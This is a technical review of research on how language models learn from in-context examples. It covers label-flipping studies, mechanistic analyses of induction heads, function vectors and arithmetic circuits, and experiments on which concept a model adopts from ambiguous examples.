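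Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, retested the effect of random labels on the open Llama and Falcon models. They measured the probability a model gave to the right label as well as whether its top answer was right. The largest model, Llama 2 70B, did worse with random labels on all nine tasks. They suggest that Min and colleagues saw little effect because they measured only top answers, used just 16 examples and tested mostly small models, some of which barely beat chance on some tasks.

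Kossen and colleagues found that flipped labels usually have a limited effect. Accuracy on the new mapping rose for a while and then levelled off, and extra instructions helped but didn't remove this limit. When the mapping changed partway through a prompt, the models relied more on the later examples. An ideal learner with no reason to think the later examples were more relevant would have weighted all the examples equally.

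All these models are several generations old, and newer ones may well follow flipped labels more reliably. Researchers still disagree about small models. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that they can't flip their labels, and cites earlier work in which smaller models struggled even with hundreds of examples. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that all the models it tested, including some with just over a billion weights, could learn flipped labels on certain tasks. The two results may be compatible, because the second study looked for improvement as examples were added, and a model can improve on flipped labels while still getting most of them wrong. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) is about the opposite problem, where the labels in a prompt override what the words mean.

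### New tasks made from familiar parts

A model that learns to label good reviews "foo" and bad ones "bar" may already distinguish good reviews from bad ones. If so, it learns only which label goes with which, not a new concept. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and say that what they call task learning might be an advanced form of task recognition.

Kossen and colleagues tested Llama 2 models on a task that couldn't have been in the pretraining text. They took private messages between two of the paper's authors and asked the models who had written each one. The models did better than chance, and larger ones did better than smaller ones. They couldn't have learned these two people's writing styles in pretraining, so they must have learned something new from the examples. But a model trained on many kinds of writing already detects features like punctuation and slang, and may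 have needed to learn only which features went with which person.

*A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction* (2023) proposes that in-context learning generally works by recombining operations found in ordinary language. This could explain a result that the Stanford post describes as puzzling. GPT-3 learned almost perfectly to label sports as animals and vegetables as sports, although probably no one had ever written such a list. The model could do this by sorting the words into familiar categories and then swapping the category names.

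Shinto and colleagues tested combination with arithmetic, where they could control exactly which tasks the model had seen. Each prompt gave examples of a rule of the form z = ax + by, with the same a and b throughout. For instance, if a is 2 and b is 1, the inputs 132 and 5532 give 5796, and the inputs 355 and 22 give 732. Both a and b could be any digit from 0 to 9, which made 100 possible rules. The researchers replaced the digits with symbols such as "%" and "{" so that the model couldn't use what it already knew about arithmetic.

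They fine-tuned a small model, ByT5, on different selections of the rules and tested it on rules in which a was 5. With four examples in the prompt, the results were:

| Rules in the training data | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 100 rules | 97.9% |
| No rule with a = 5, but some with b = 5 | 82.5% |
| No rule with a = 5 or b = 5 | 6.6% |

The second row is good evidence for combination, because the model had learned to multiply the second number by 5 and could often do the same with the first. It needed a variety of training rules to do this. When the researchers cut the number of rules from 90 to 30, its accuracy fell from 82.5 to 0.3 per cent.

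The third row suggests that the model couldn't build the missing operation from the examples. Yet the researchers could tell from the model's activations which of the 100 rules a prompt contained, with 99.3 per cent accuracy. The model apparently encoded which rule the prompt contained but couldn't carry it out. This was one small model with an unusual design, trained only on this format, so the failure doesn't show that large models can't learn new operations in context.

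In another small-scale experiment with a similar result, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, trained a GPT-2 model on some kinds of mathematical function and then gave it examples of other kinds. The model behaved as if it were fitting a familiar kind of function to the examples. In the same way, someone who knew only straight lines might look at points on a curve and draw the straight line closest to them.

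### Does it count as learning?

*Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) uses a mathematical definition in which a learner has learned a task if its error is very likely to stay below some limit, even when the test cases come from a different distribution than the examples. This is stricter than textbook definitions, which usually assume that both come from the same distribution. It suits the question of whether examples fix a concept, because someone who has learned what "even" means can apply it to unusual numbers too.

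The study tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE on nine tasks, with up to 100 examples in each prompt, and collected 1.89 million predictions from each model. One task was to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s has an even number of 0s. Others were to find "abcabb" in a longer string, check whether one string is the reverse of another, follow a path through a maze, and work out the balance left in a vending machine.

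Average accuracy was highest with 50 to 100 examples, far more than the handful people usually give. De Wynter tried no more than 100, so accuracy could peak at a higher number. The best average across the four models was 94 per cent for finding "abcabb", 80 per cent for recognising an even number of 0s, 63 per cent for following a path through a whole maze and 16 per cent for calculating the vending machine's balance. A small neural network reached 95 per cent on the even number of 0s, but it was trained on 2,000 labelled strings, at least twenty times as many examples as the language models were given.

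De Wynter also replaced the instructions with random words and left the examples unchanged. Accuracy started low, but with enough examples it approached or matched the accuracy with sensible instructions. The examples could therefore make up for missing instructions, but they may not have taught the models anything new. Checking for an even number of 0s is a standard exercise in computer science, and the models could have recognized it. Putting random words into worked solutions did much more harm, reducing average accuracy to 23 per cent.

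One variation casts doubt on whether the models were learning from the labels. When every example in GPT-4o's prompt had a negative label, its average accuracy was at least as high as when the examples had both positive and negative labels, although the results varied more. A learner that relied only on the examples should have answered "no" every time. But many of the prompts also described the task, and GPT-4o could have used that description.

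Accuracy fell as the test cases became less like the examples, for instance when the mazes were a different size. The fall was slight on average, but it was more than three times as steep with chain-of-thought prompts, in which the model writes out its steps, as with examples alone. Even so, chain-of-thought prompts often gave the best scores on familiar cases. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is mathematically a form of learning, but not a robust one, because it relies too much on regularities in the particular examples. The study did not test reasoning models, which de Wynter expects to do better but still have some of the same problems.

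Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, ask whether models only repeat what they memorized in pretraining. They gave models a random series of tokens, then some unrelated tokens, then the beginning of the first series again. The correct answer was the token that had come next the first time. Every model with at least 410 million weights was right more than 90 per cent of the time. Because the series were random, the models can't have memorized them in pretraining.

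But the models made more mistakes when copying tokens that were probably rare in their training text. Niu and colleagues take this as evidence against an exact rule that works for any token. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a model could have a general copying rule and still be worse at recognizing rare tokens, much as people make more mistakes when they copy an unfamiliar alphabet.

Another of their tests gives stronger evidence against a general rule. Each example listed four random tokens and then repeated the one in a certain position, such as the second. The model had to do the same with four new tokens. Pythia-12B got 78 per cent right for the first position, 22 for the second, 30 for the third and 90 for the fourth. The newer Llama 3.1 8B got 88, 40, 34 and 99 per cent. If these models had a rule for picking the token in any given position, the middle positions shouldn't have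 been so much harder. Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is more than memorization but less than a symbolic algorithm, a procedure that works the same way whatever symbols it is given.

### How much the examples have to supply

Each of the three accounts may be right about some prompts, because the information a prompt has to supply depends on how much of the concept the model already has. If the model already distinguishes good reviews from bad ones, "foo" and "bar" can be assigned in only two ways, and one clear example is enough to show which label goes with which kind of review. If the model knows the separate parts of a task, the examples have to show which parts to use and how to combine them.

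There are 2^100 possible extensions for a concept defined over a hundred numbers, so identifying one without prior knowledge would take a hundred labels. Twenty labels can distinguish at most 2^20 concepts, or about a million, but that could be enough to choose among the concepts people have names for. A few examples can be enough to select "odd numbers" because they need to provide very little of the concept's content, and the model's pretraining provides the labels for the other numbers.

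If the examples in a prompt select a concept the model already has, the model's mistakes come from that concept too. Suppose its concept of an odd number is unreliable for long numbers. Three small odd numbers may select that concept, and thirty more would only make the selection more certain. If the model then labels 41 correctly, the writer can infer that the prompt probably selected something like "odd numbers", but very little about how well the model already understood odd numbers.

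## How a network turns examples into a rule

Researchers can rarely tell from a model's answers whether it selected a concept it already had or built a new one. They can also study the network's computation directly, because they can read and change every number it computes. For some simple number rules, they have traced much of the computation that leads from the examples to the answer.

Nearly all language models are transformers, a type of network that keeps a list of numbers, called a vector, for each token in the prompt. In Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, each vector has 4,096 numbers. The network updates the vectors in a series of layers, then predicts the next token from the last token's vector. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations and, unlike the weights, change with every prompt.

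Each layer contains attention heads and neurons. An attention head moves information between tokens. For each token, it assigns weights to that token and the earlier ones, then mixes information from their vectors in proportion to those weights. Neurons process each token's vector separately. Information from the examples can therefore reach the end of the prompt only through attention heads, so most research on in-context learning starts with them.

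### Copying what came next

The best-understood kind of head is the induction head, which researchers at Anthropic first found in very small models. It carries out a short algorithm:

```
The current token is A.
1. Find an earlier place in the text where A occurred.
2. Find the token B that came right after it.
3. Make B more likely as the next token.
```

After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head makes "sat" more likely. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explains that this takes two heads in different layers. The first adds a record of the previous token to each token's vector, so the vector for "sat" records that "cat" came before it. The second is the induction head itself. At the later "cat", it attends to tokens whose record matches "cat", and so finds "sat". The algorithm works for any pair of tokens, including random ones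 that never occurred together in training.

Olsson and colleagues suggest that induction heads account for most in-context learning, perhaps by matching similar tokens as well as identical ones. In small models, disabling these heads greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, the evidence was mostly that induction heads form early in training, at the same time as models abruptly get better at using earlier text. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports disabling induction heads in somewhat larger models than the small ones. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights then predicted artificial sequences no better than chance, while a model with 3 billion did much worse than before but still beat chance.

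Copying could produce an answer to the opening prompt. After "41:", an induction head would attend to the "yes" that follows each earlier colon and make "yes" more likely. It would do the same after "22:", so a "yes" for 41 is weak evidence that the model has detected oddness at all.

### Moving a task from one prompt to another

Researchers use activation patching to find out which activations matter. They run the model on one prompt and save some of its activations. Then they run it on a second prompt, either replacing the corresponding activations with the saved ones or adding the saved ones to them. If the answer changes to one that suits the first prompt, the saved activations carried the relevant information.

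Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used patching to test whether a model condenses its examples into a single vector. One of their prompts was:

```
Apple → Red
Lime → Green
Plum →
```

They saved the last arrow's vector at a middle layer. They then ran the model on "Corn →" alone and replaced the arrow's vector with the saved one. If that vector contains the task, the model should answer "Yellow" without seeing any examples. (Plum is only a placeholder, so that the vector can't contain anything about corn.)

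On 18 simple tasks, such as translating a word or naming a capital city, this procedure kept 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy that seven open models had with examples in the prompt. With neither the examples nor the vector, the models reached only 10 to 20 per cent. When the vector conflicted with the examples, the output usually matched the vector. In one test, the prompt's examples turned verbs into the past tense, but the inserted vector came from examples that added "-ing". The model gave the "-ing" form 95 per cent of the time.

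In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Todd, Li and colleagues looked for the heads that carry this information. They recorded each head's average output over many prompts for a task, such as giving a word's opposite. Then they shuffled the answers in the examples so the prompt no longer showed the rule. While the model processed a shuffled prompt, they replaced one head's output with its earlier average and measured how much more probable the right answer became.

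GPT-J, an open model, has 448 heads. Todd and colleagues took the ten with the largest effect across many tasks and, for each task, added up their average outputs to get the task's function vector. They added this vector to the model's activations about a third of the way through the network. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, counting only words that the model gets right with ten proper examples.

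| Prompt | GPT-J | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 5.5% | 8.2% |
| No examples, function vector added | 57.5% | 83.8% |
| Shuffled examples | 39.1% | 52.3% |
| Shuffled examples, function vector added | 90.8% | 96.5% |

The vector also works in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J had to define a word, it almost never gave the opposite, but with the function vector for opposites added, it did so about half the time.

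A function vector has little effect if researchers add it in the last layers. Todd and colleagues conclude that it triggers a procedure that later layers carry out. This makes sense because one vector could hardly contain the opposite of every English word, so the later layers must supply the opposites. For familiar tasks like finding opposites, then, the examples seem to select something the model has already learned. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares the heads that carry function vectors with induction heads and finds that few-shot accuracy depends mainly on the function-vector heads.

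Several examples combine in a surprisingly simple way. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, extracted a separate vector for each example by preventing the end of the prompt from attending to the others. A weighted sum of these vectors came close to the function vector for the whole prompt. (*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) had proposed something similar for task vectors.)

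The weight each example gets depends partly on how informative it is. In a list of verbs and their past tenses, for instance, "go → went" is more informative than "put → put", which also fits the rule "copy the word". In one test, three of ten examples fitted only the past tense. When the model had to process each example separately, these three got 32 per cent of the attention that the relevant heads gave to examples, close to an equal share. When the model could use earlier examples to process later ones, as it normally does, the figure rose to 61 per cent.

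### Off-by-one addition

A model has seen countless opposites and capital cities in its training text, but probably very few lists like this:

```
1+1=3
2+2=5
3+3=
```

Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, call this off-by-one addition. A model could keep to ordinary arithmetic and answer 6, or follow the examples and answer 7. All six open models they tested learned to add the extra one and did better with more examples. The best two, Llama-3 8B and Phi-4, were nearly perfect with eight examples. The models couldn't have copied the answers, because no example had the same answer as the test sum.

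To find the heads responsible in Google's Gemma-2 9B, Ye and colleagues also ran the model on the same sums with correct answers (1+1=2, 2+2=4). Then, in the off-by-one prompt, they replaced one head's output with its output from the ordinary prompt. If this moved the model's answer from 7 towards 6, the head was helping to add the one. They used path patching, a refinement that lets the replaced output affect only a chosen later part of the network. This also shows which heads pass information to which.

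They found three groups of heads:

- Previous-token heads work at the answers in the examples. At the 3 in "1+1=3", they attend to the equals sign before it, where the model has presumably already worked out that the answer should be 2.
- Function induction heads work at the final equals sign. They attend to the answers in the examples and bring forward the information that each was one too high.
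- Consolidation heads, in the last two layers, appear to combine this with the ordinary sum.

The first two groups of heads are connected in much the same way as the two heads that copy tokens. But here the later heads fetch the difference between an expected answer and the actual one, and the model can apply that difference to a new sum.

The description of what each group records is partly an interpretation, but the evidence that the function induction heads are necessary is strong. With 16 examples, Gemma got 86 per cent of off-by-one sums right. When Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of six function induction heads with those from the ordinary prompt, accuracy fell to zero, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Doing the same to six random heads changed little. Researchers can therefore remove the extra step and leave ordinary addition intact.

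The model adds one by combining the outputs of several heads, none of which does it alone. Ye and colleagues added each head's output to a prompt that only repeats numbers ("2=2", then "3="). One head made the next number up more likely, another made the next number down less likely, a third made all larger digits more likely, and a fourth made the original number less likely. Together, nine heads produced the full effect.

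Llama-3 8B and Llama-2 7B have the same three groups, though the groups are less clear in Mistral 7B. In Llama-2, the function induction heads are in the last few layers, well after the heads that Todd and colleagues found. Ye and colleagues suggest that the late heads are useful when one step depends on the result of another.

### When adding two isn't the rule

The same six heads also help with other altered versions of familiar tasks, including adding two to every sum, moving each letter two places along the alphabet, and giving the letter after the correct choice in a multiple-choice question. Replacing their outputs made Gemma less accurate on each altered task and more likely to give the ordinary answer. The model could still do some of the letter and multiple-choice tasks, so other parts of the network must contribute to those.

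Addition in base 8 is a harder case. A column carries when it reaches 8 instead of 10, so 25 + 16 is 43. If the units carry, a two-digit answer looks like the ordinary sum plus 2; otherwise, it looks like the ordinary sum. Examples with a carry therefore also fit the simpler rule "add two to every sum". Ye and colleagues gave Gemma 32 examples per prompt and tested 100 prompts of each kind.

| Units digits add up to | Test sum, for instance | Ordinary answer | Add two | Base 8 | Prompts in which Gemma adjusted the digits correctly |
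|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 8 | 60 + 16 | 76 | 78 | 76 | 93 |
| 8 or 9 | 13 + 35 | 48 | 50 | 50 | 16 |
| 10 or more | 25 + 16 | 41 | 43 | 43 | 14 |

A model that always added two would get every sum in the first row wrong. Gemma mostly made the opposite mistake and gave the ordinary sum when it should have changed it. It changed digits more often when a change was needed, so it may have learned a little about when to add two. But it had clearly not learned base-8 addition, although it would score high on a test with few carries.

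When Ye and colleagues replaced the six heads' outputs, Gemma left both digits of the ordinary sum unchanged in all 300 prompts. The few correct adjustments it otherwise made therefore depended on heads it also uses to add one. These heads can supply a fixed change, but base 8 also requires a rule for when to apply it.

### Where the network keeps k

In off-by-one addition, the prompt contains a plus sign. Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, studied prompts in which only the examples indicate what to add:

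```
5 → 8
1 → 4
2 →
```

The rule is to add a constant k, which is 3 here. The test item, the number 2, gives no hint of k. In many other tasks the test item does give a hint. For example, the name of a country may suggest that the answer is its capital.

Given five examples, Llama-3-8B-instruct got 87 per cent of such prompts right, for inputs from 1 to 100 and k from 1 to 30. Hu and colleagues searched its 1,024 heads for those whose outputs made the best function vectors. Three heads, one in layer 13 and two in layer 15, carried most of the information about k. With a function vector in which only these three heads' outputs varied with k, the model got 79 per cent right without any examples. The vector also included the outputs of 30 other heads, which were the same for every k and probably helped with things like making the answer a number.

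When the researchers made the three heads give the same output for every k, accuracy on ordinary five-example prompts fell from 87 to 43 per cent. Doing the same to random sets of three other heads made almost no difference. But 43 per cent is still far better than guessing among 30 values of k, so other parts of the network must also carry some of the information.

Each head's output has 128 dimensions, but almost all the variation between different values of k lies along six well-chosen directions, which define a subspace. When Hu and colleagues discarded everything outside this subspace, accuracy without examples fell only from 79 to 76 per cent.

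The activations in this subspace rise and fall regularly as k increases. A quantity with period 10 has the same value for 3, 13 and 23, so it gives the units digit but not the tens digit. Four of the six dimensions have periods of 2, 5 or 10 and encode the units digit of k. The other two have periods of 25 and 50 and encode roughly how large k is, which gives the tens digit. When the researchers kept only the first four dimensions of a head's output, the model usually got the units digit right, even when its full answer was wrong. When they removed those four, it often got the units digit wrong.

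The examples may never show k itself. If k is 13, the prompt might contain "20 → 33", and the model has to find the difference between the two numbers. The three heads get it mainly from the answer in each example. When Hu and colleagues mixed different values of k in one prompt, the signal from each answer matched the difference in its own pair.

Errors in these signals may also partly cancel, because the signals from different examples tended to vary in opposite directions. Hu and colleagues call this self-correction, though the correlation doesn't prove that the model detects a mistake and corrects it.

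Qwen-2.5-7B fits this description less well. It got 91 per cent right with examples, but its best three heads gave only 29 per cent without examples, and just one showed the periodic pattern. Hu and colleagues suspect that this is because Qwen splits numbers into single digits, while Llama has a single token for each number below 100.

### The number code that pretraining supplies

Language models represent numbers in a similar way when they do ordinary addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B add numbers below 100. They found that a number's vector contains a part that grows steadily with the number and several parts that move around circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle with period 10, the numbers 0 to 9 are evenly spaced and 10 returns to the position of 0. Combined with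 the steady growth, this circle becomes a helix, a spiral in which 13 is directly above 3.

With this code, a model can add by turning the dials. To add 5 to 7 on the dial with period 10, the model starts at 7 and turns the dial five places to 2, the units digit of 12. The dial with period 100 gives the approximate size of the answer, and the dials with shorter periods make it precise.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by replacing a number's activations in GPT-J with values calculated from the helix. For addition, the calculated values had about 86 per cent of the effect of the real activations. For multiplying by 1.5, they had only about two thirds of the effect, so the network probably also represents numbers in ways that the helix doesn't capture.

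Nikankin and colleagues (2024) give a rival account, in which models do arithmetic with many rules of thumb, each carried out by particular neurons, rather than a single algorithm. The two accounts may be compatible. A neuron that responds only to odd sums follows a rule of thumb, but it could also work with neurons for other periods to turn the dials.

The decimal periods seem to come from the training data. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports periods of 2, 5 and 10 in transformers, older kinds of network and even simple word vectors, all trained on text. Only some of these models arrange numbers so that a simple classifier can read off the remainder after division. Models can learn this arrangement from ordinary text or from addition problems whose numbers span several tokens.

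A quantity with period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones, so a model with this code can distinguish them before it processes 15, 39 and 35. But the model might not use this distinction to answer the opening prompt.

### Six months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition to find the month six months after August. It treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. It does not move six places round a circle, although earlier research had found that it represents the months in one.

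They showed this by patching activations from layer 18 in both directions. Inserting activations from "6+8=" into a question about other months tended to make the model answer "February". Inserting activations from the question about August into an unrelated sum made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114. Across all the months questions, patching into a sum produced the expected number (or that number plus 100) more than 60 per cent of the time, and never a month. Sums of 9 and 21 also stayed distinct, although both correspond to September, so the model had not yet reduced the sum to a number from 1 to 12.

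In layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of that layer's total, account for most of the layer's contribution to answers about months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. Switching them off reduced accuracy on plain sums from 95 to 24 per cent. They fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, even for questions about the seven-day week. Two of them distinguish odd sums from even ones. Without those two, the model gave more probability to the months on either side of the right one.

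The model can also add correctly and still give the wrong month. For example, it failed to say which month comes twenty months after October. In 63 per cent of cases, patching from a months question that the model answered wrongly still produced the right sum, such as 30 for the October question. The error in those cases must have come from converting the sum to a month, a step that Feucht and colleagues did not analyse.

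### The examples set a value

In the add-k prompts, the examples supply one number, k. The network's way of representing numbers and its ability to add come from training. Statisticians call a quantity like k a parameter, a value that must be set before an otherwise fixed rule can give answers.

If a model is already set up to add a constant, the single example "5 → 8" is enough to set the constant to 3. The example also fits "double the number and subtract 2", but heads that extract only the difference between the two numbers can't represent that rule, so their structure acts as an inductive bias. A model may well have other heads for doubling, and Hu and colleagues did not test whether the same three heads respond to a prompt that involves doubling.

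Off-by-one addition also has a parameter, the amount to add to each sum. It fits the account of in-context learning as task composition, since the model adds an extra step to ordinary addition. But the model could already do both parts, and the examples determine only how much the extra step adds.

### How far a mechanism extends

These experiments covered small numbers, usually ones that fit in a single token, and their results are averages, so they don't establish that a model uses the same heads for every input. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their three groups of heads don't fully account for off-by-one addition even in the range they studied. Feucht and colleagues probably missed some neurons, because the 28 they found did worst when both numbers in a sum were large.

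Patching can also exaggerate how much a part of the network matters. Feucht and colleagues had to make the periodic signals ten times as strong as normal to change answers by adjusting those signals directly. So the signals can influence the answer, but at their usual strength the model may also rely on other information.

The findings may not carry over to other models. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors failed to make Gemma 3 models perform a task without examples, although they had otherwise seemed to capture similar information to task vectors. Nearly all the models in this research are also small and old by current standards.

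Even for Llama-3-8B, these results don't show how the model would handle a k of 300. It might use the same three heads, or a different method that gives the same answers for every k up to 30.

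## Which concept a model adopts when the examples allow several

The example "5 → 8" fits both "add 3" and "double the number and subtract 2". To find out which rule a model took from it, researchers can ask about 6, for which the first rule gives 9 and the second gives 10. A test case on which two hypotheses disagree, although both fit the examples, is a disambiguating item. With enough of these items, researchers can find out which concepts a model prefers without tracing its computation.

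### Film reviews and restaurant reviews

*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) describes tests of this kind for GPT-3. One prompt contains 16 reviews, of which eight are favourable film reviews labelled 1 and eight are unfavourable restaurant reviews labelled 0. The labels could stand for either sentiment (whether the reviewer was pleased) or topic. The model then labels favourable restaurant reviews and unfavourable film reviews, for which sentiment and topic give different labels.

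The h-accuracy of a hypothesis h is the share of these test items that the model labels as h predicts. The following example is invented.

| Test review | Label by sentiment | Label by topic | Model's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The noodles were superb." | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "Lovely staff, and we'll be back." | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "The plot made no sense." | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "I left the cinema halfway through." | 0 | 1 | 1 |

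The model agrees with sentiment on three items out of four and with topic on one, so its sentiment-accuracy is 75 per cent and its topic-accuracy is 25 per cent. The two always add up to 100 because there are only two labels and the hypotheses never agree on a test item. A score of 50 per cent means that the model favours neither hypothesis, but we can't tell why from the score alone. For example, a model that answered 1 every time would also get 50 per cent.

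The real tests had 1,200 items for each pair of features, and the researchers averaged the results over three sets of 16 examples. They also used comments that might be toxic, pairs of sentences in which the first might imply the second, and yes-or-no questions about a passage. In each task, they tested whether the model adopted the feature people normally ask about or an alternative such as length or punctuation.

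They compared two versions of GPT-3. OpenAI had trained the original, davinci, only to predict text, and had trained text-davinci-002 to follow instructions as well. The table gives the h-accuracy of the usual feature.

| Usual feature | Rival feature | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Film or restaurant | 56% | 92% |
| Sentiment | Final exclamation mark or full stop | 98% | 99% |
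| Toxicity | Average over several rivals | 46% | 46% |
| Whether one sentence implies the other | Kind of text the sentences come from | 12% | 66% |
| Answer to the question | Average over several rivals | 38% | 73% |

Both models had a strong bias toward sentiment over punctuation, and neither had much bias on toxic comments. Given pairs of sentences, davinci mostly sorted them by the kind of source they came from, such as government documents or fiction, while text-davinci-002 did not. Si and colleagues suggest that text-davinci-002 may have been trained on similar tasks when it learned to follow instructions. If so, its inductive bias partly reflects what people usually ask for, which helps with common requests but not with unusual ones.

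### Four ways to change the preference

A user who wants the labels to follow topic has several ways to make that clearer, and Si and colleagues tried four of them separately:

- replacing 1 and 0 with label words that hint at the feature, such as "positive" and "negative"
- putting an instruction before the examples that names the feature
- adding a one-sentence explanation to each example, for instance that the review comes from a film site and the answer is therefore 1
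- replacing half of the 16 examples with disambiguating ones

The first row below gives the average h-accuracy of the intended feature with the original prompt. The other rows give the change in percentage points. The two columns for the usual feature leave out sentiment, which the models already preferred.

| Prompt | Usual feature intended, davinci | Usual feature intended, text-davinci-002 | Rival intended, davinci | Rival intended, text-davinci-002 |
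|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.5 | 59.1 | 46.9 | 30.5 |
| Label words | +11.9 | +7.1 | +15.6 | +24.4 |
| Instruction | +1.6 | +12.2 | −2.4 | +24.2 |
| Explanations | +14.4 | +6.9 | +14.3 | +33.8 |
| Disambiguating examples | +12.9 | +9.4 | +18.6 | +21.1 |

On average, the instruction made davinci slightly less likely to use the rival feature. With the film and restaurant reviews, telling davinci to go by the source lowered its topic-accuracy from 44 to 22 per cent, while the same instruction raised text-davinci-002's topic-accuracy from 8 to 99 per cent. This difference isn't very surprising, since an instruction is just more text to a model that has learned only to continue text.

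The disambiguating examples did not always change which feature a model used, even though labelling by sentiment got eight of the 16 labels wrong. Both models switched to topic more than 99 per cent of the time when the intended feature was whether a text was about films or restaurants. But when the intended feature was the final punctuation mark, text-davinci-002 still labelled by sentiment in 98 per cent of cases. A Bayesian player of the number game would have given sentiment a probability of zero after the first label that contradicted it, or a very low one if labels can contain mistakes.

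Explanations worked better here, raising the punctuation-accuracy to about 50 per cent. More generally, Si and colleagues found it hard to steer the models towards features that have little to do with meaning, such as length or whether two sentences share words. They suspect that models have trouble recognising some of these features. A model that doesn't detect how a review ends can't adopt a concept about endings, however clear the examples are.

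Both models are very old, and a current one would probably follow an instruction about punctuation easily. The method remains more useful than the figures because it requires only a model's answers and can therefore be used on current models.

### People on the same ambiguous tasks

In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) gave people and models the same ambiguous examples. In their set of tests, AmbiBench, every sentence has two features that might determine its label. For instance, "The researcher is in the museum" mentions a human being and an indoor place, so if its label is X, X could mean either. The tests use six features, arranged in three pairs.

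In the first experiment, each prompt had two labelled sentences that differed in both features, followed by a third sentence to label. An instruction either named the feature that mattered or had "category withheld" in place of the name. When the instruction named the feature, people made no mistakes on five of the six tasks. The largest models that OpenAI had trained with human feedback did almost as well, and the other models did poorly.

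With the category withheld, nobody could know the answer, and people and many of the models scored about 50 per cent. But people were right every time when the intended feature was whether the sentence contained a negation ("may not be in the film studio"). The word "not" evidently stands out so much to people that they all assumed it was the intended feature. The models didn't share this preference, so a person who wrote this prompt could easily think the examples were clearer than they were.

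In the second experiment, participants got no instructions. They labelled 20 sentences one at a time and saw the right answer after each. The first answer leaves two hypotheses, one for each feature. If the features vary independently and each value is equally common, every later sentence has an even chance of ruling one out. The probability that both still fit after n examples is therefore 1/2^(n−1), which is one in eight after four examples and one in 512 after ten.

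People and models all learned more slowly than an ideal learner would. The best model, text-davinci-002, did significantly better than the people, some of whom may have been tired or distracted. The comparison with an ideal learner is also a little unfair, because the ideal learner considers only the two relevant features, while a person might reasonably wonder about the sentence's length or first letter.

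Tamkin and colleagues then fine-tuned the original davinci on 272 ambiguous prompts from four of the tasks and tested it on the other two. It matched text-davinci-002 and seemed to surpass it on the first eight examples. Fine-tuning on similar prompts in which only one feature varied did not improve performance. The model fine-tuned on ambiguous prompts had apparently learned something general about using later examples to choose between features, since the features in the test were new to it.

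Newer models can also fill gaps in a request by inferring what the speaker probably meant. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) tested recent GPT, Claude and Gemini models on building instructions that left out details. When the speaker relied on listeners to infer the details from context, the GPT model made the expected inference in 98 per cent of cases, Claude in 92 per cent and Gemini in 89 per cent. They needed no examples to do so. This inductive bias is useful when the speaker is cooperative, but a different one is needed when the speaker means exactly what the words say.

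### Examples that tell rival concepts apart

If a prompt has room for only a few examples, it matters a great deal which ones the writer chooses. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, illustrate this with countries and cities:

```
Japan → Tokyo
France → Paris
USA →
```

If a prompt pairs Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris, the rule could be "country to capital" or "country to largest city". For the United States, the first rule gives Washington and the second gives New York. Adding more countries like Japan and France wouldn't show which rule is meant, because their capitals are also their largest cities. Pairing Australia with Sydney and Turkey with Istanbul would, because neither city is a capital.

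They also have a formula for this, which builds on the theory of Xie and colleagues that a model infers a hidden task from its examples. With enough examples, the error is at most

```
β × e^(−αN) + the model's own error
```

where N is the number of examples, α measures how strongly an average example favours the intended task over its closest rival, and β covers everything that doesn't depend on N. If the rival fits every example equally well, α is zero, and the first term stays the same however many examples there are.

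To test this, Tong and colleagues gave two open models, Qwen3-30B and Qwen3-235B, examples that each paired a country with a sport. The "identifying" prompts paired each country with a distinctive national or traditional sport. In the "ambiguous" prompts, several rules could explain the pairings. A second task paired companies with people, such as their founders. Both kinds of prompt used the same test questions. The table gives accuracy with 2, 4 and 8 examples, averaged over five repetitions.

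| Task and model | Examples | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports, Qwen3-30B | Ambiguous | 12% | 15% | 16% |
| | Identifying | 18% | 41% | 56% |
| Sports, Qwen3-235B | Ambiguous | 27% | 27% | 20% |
| | Identifying | 42% | 54% | 60% |
| People, Qwen3-30B | Ambiguous | 74% | 78% | 82% |
| | Identifying | 91% | 95% | 99% |
| People, Qwen3-235B | Ambiguous | 71% | 71% | 65% |
| | Identifying | 94% | 93% | 85% |

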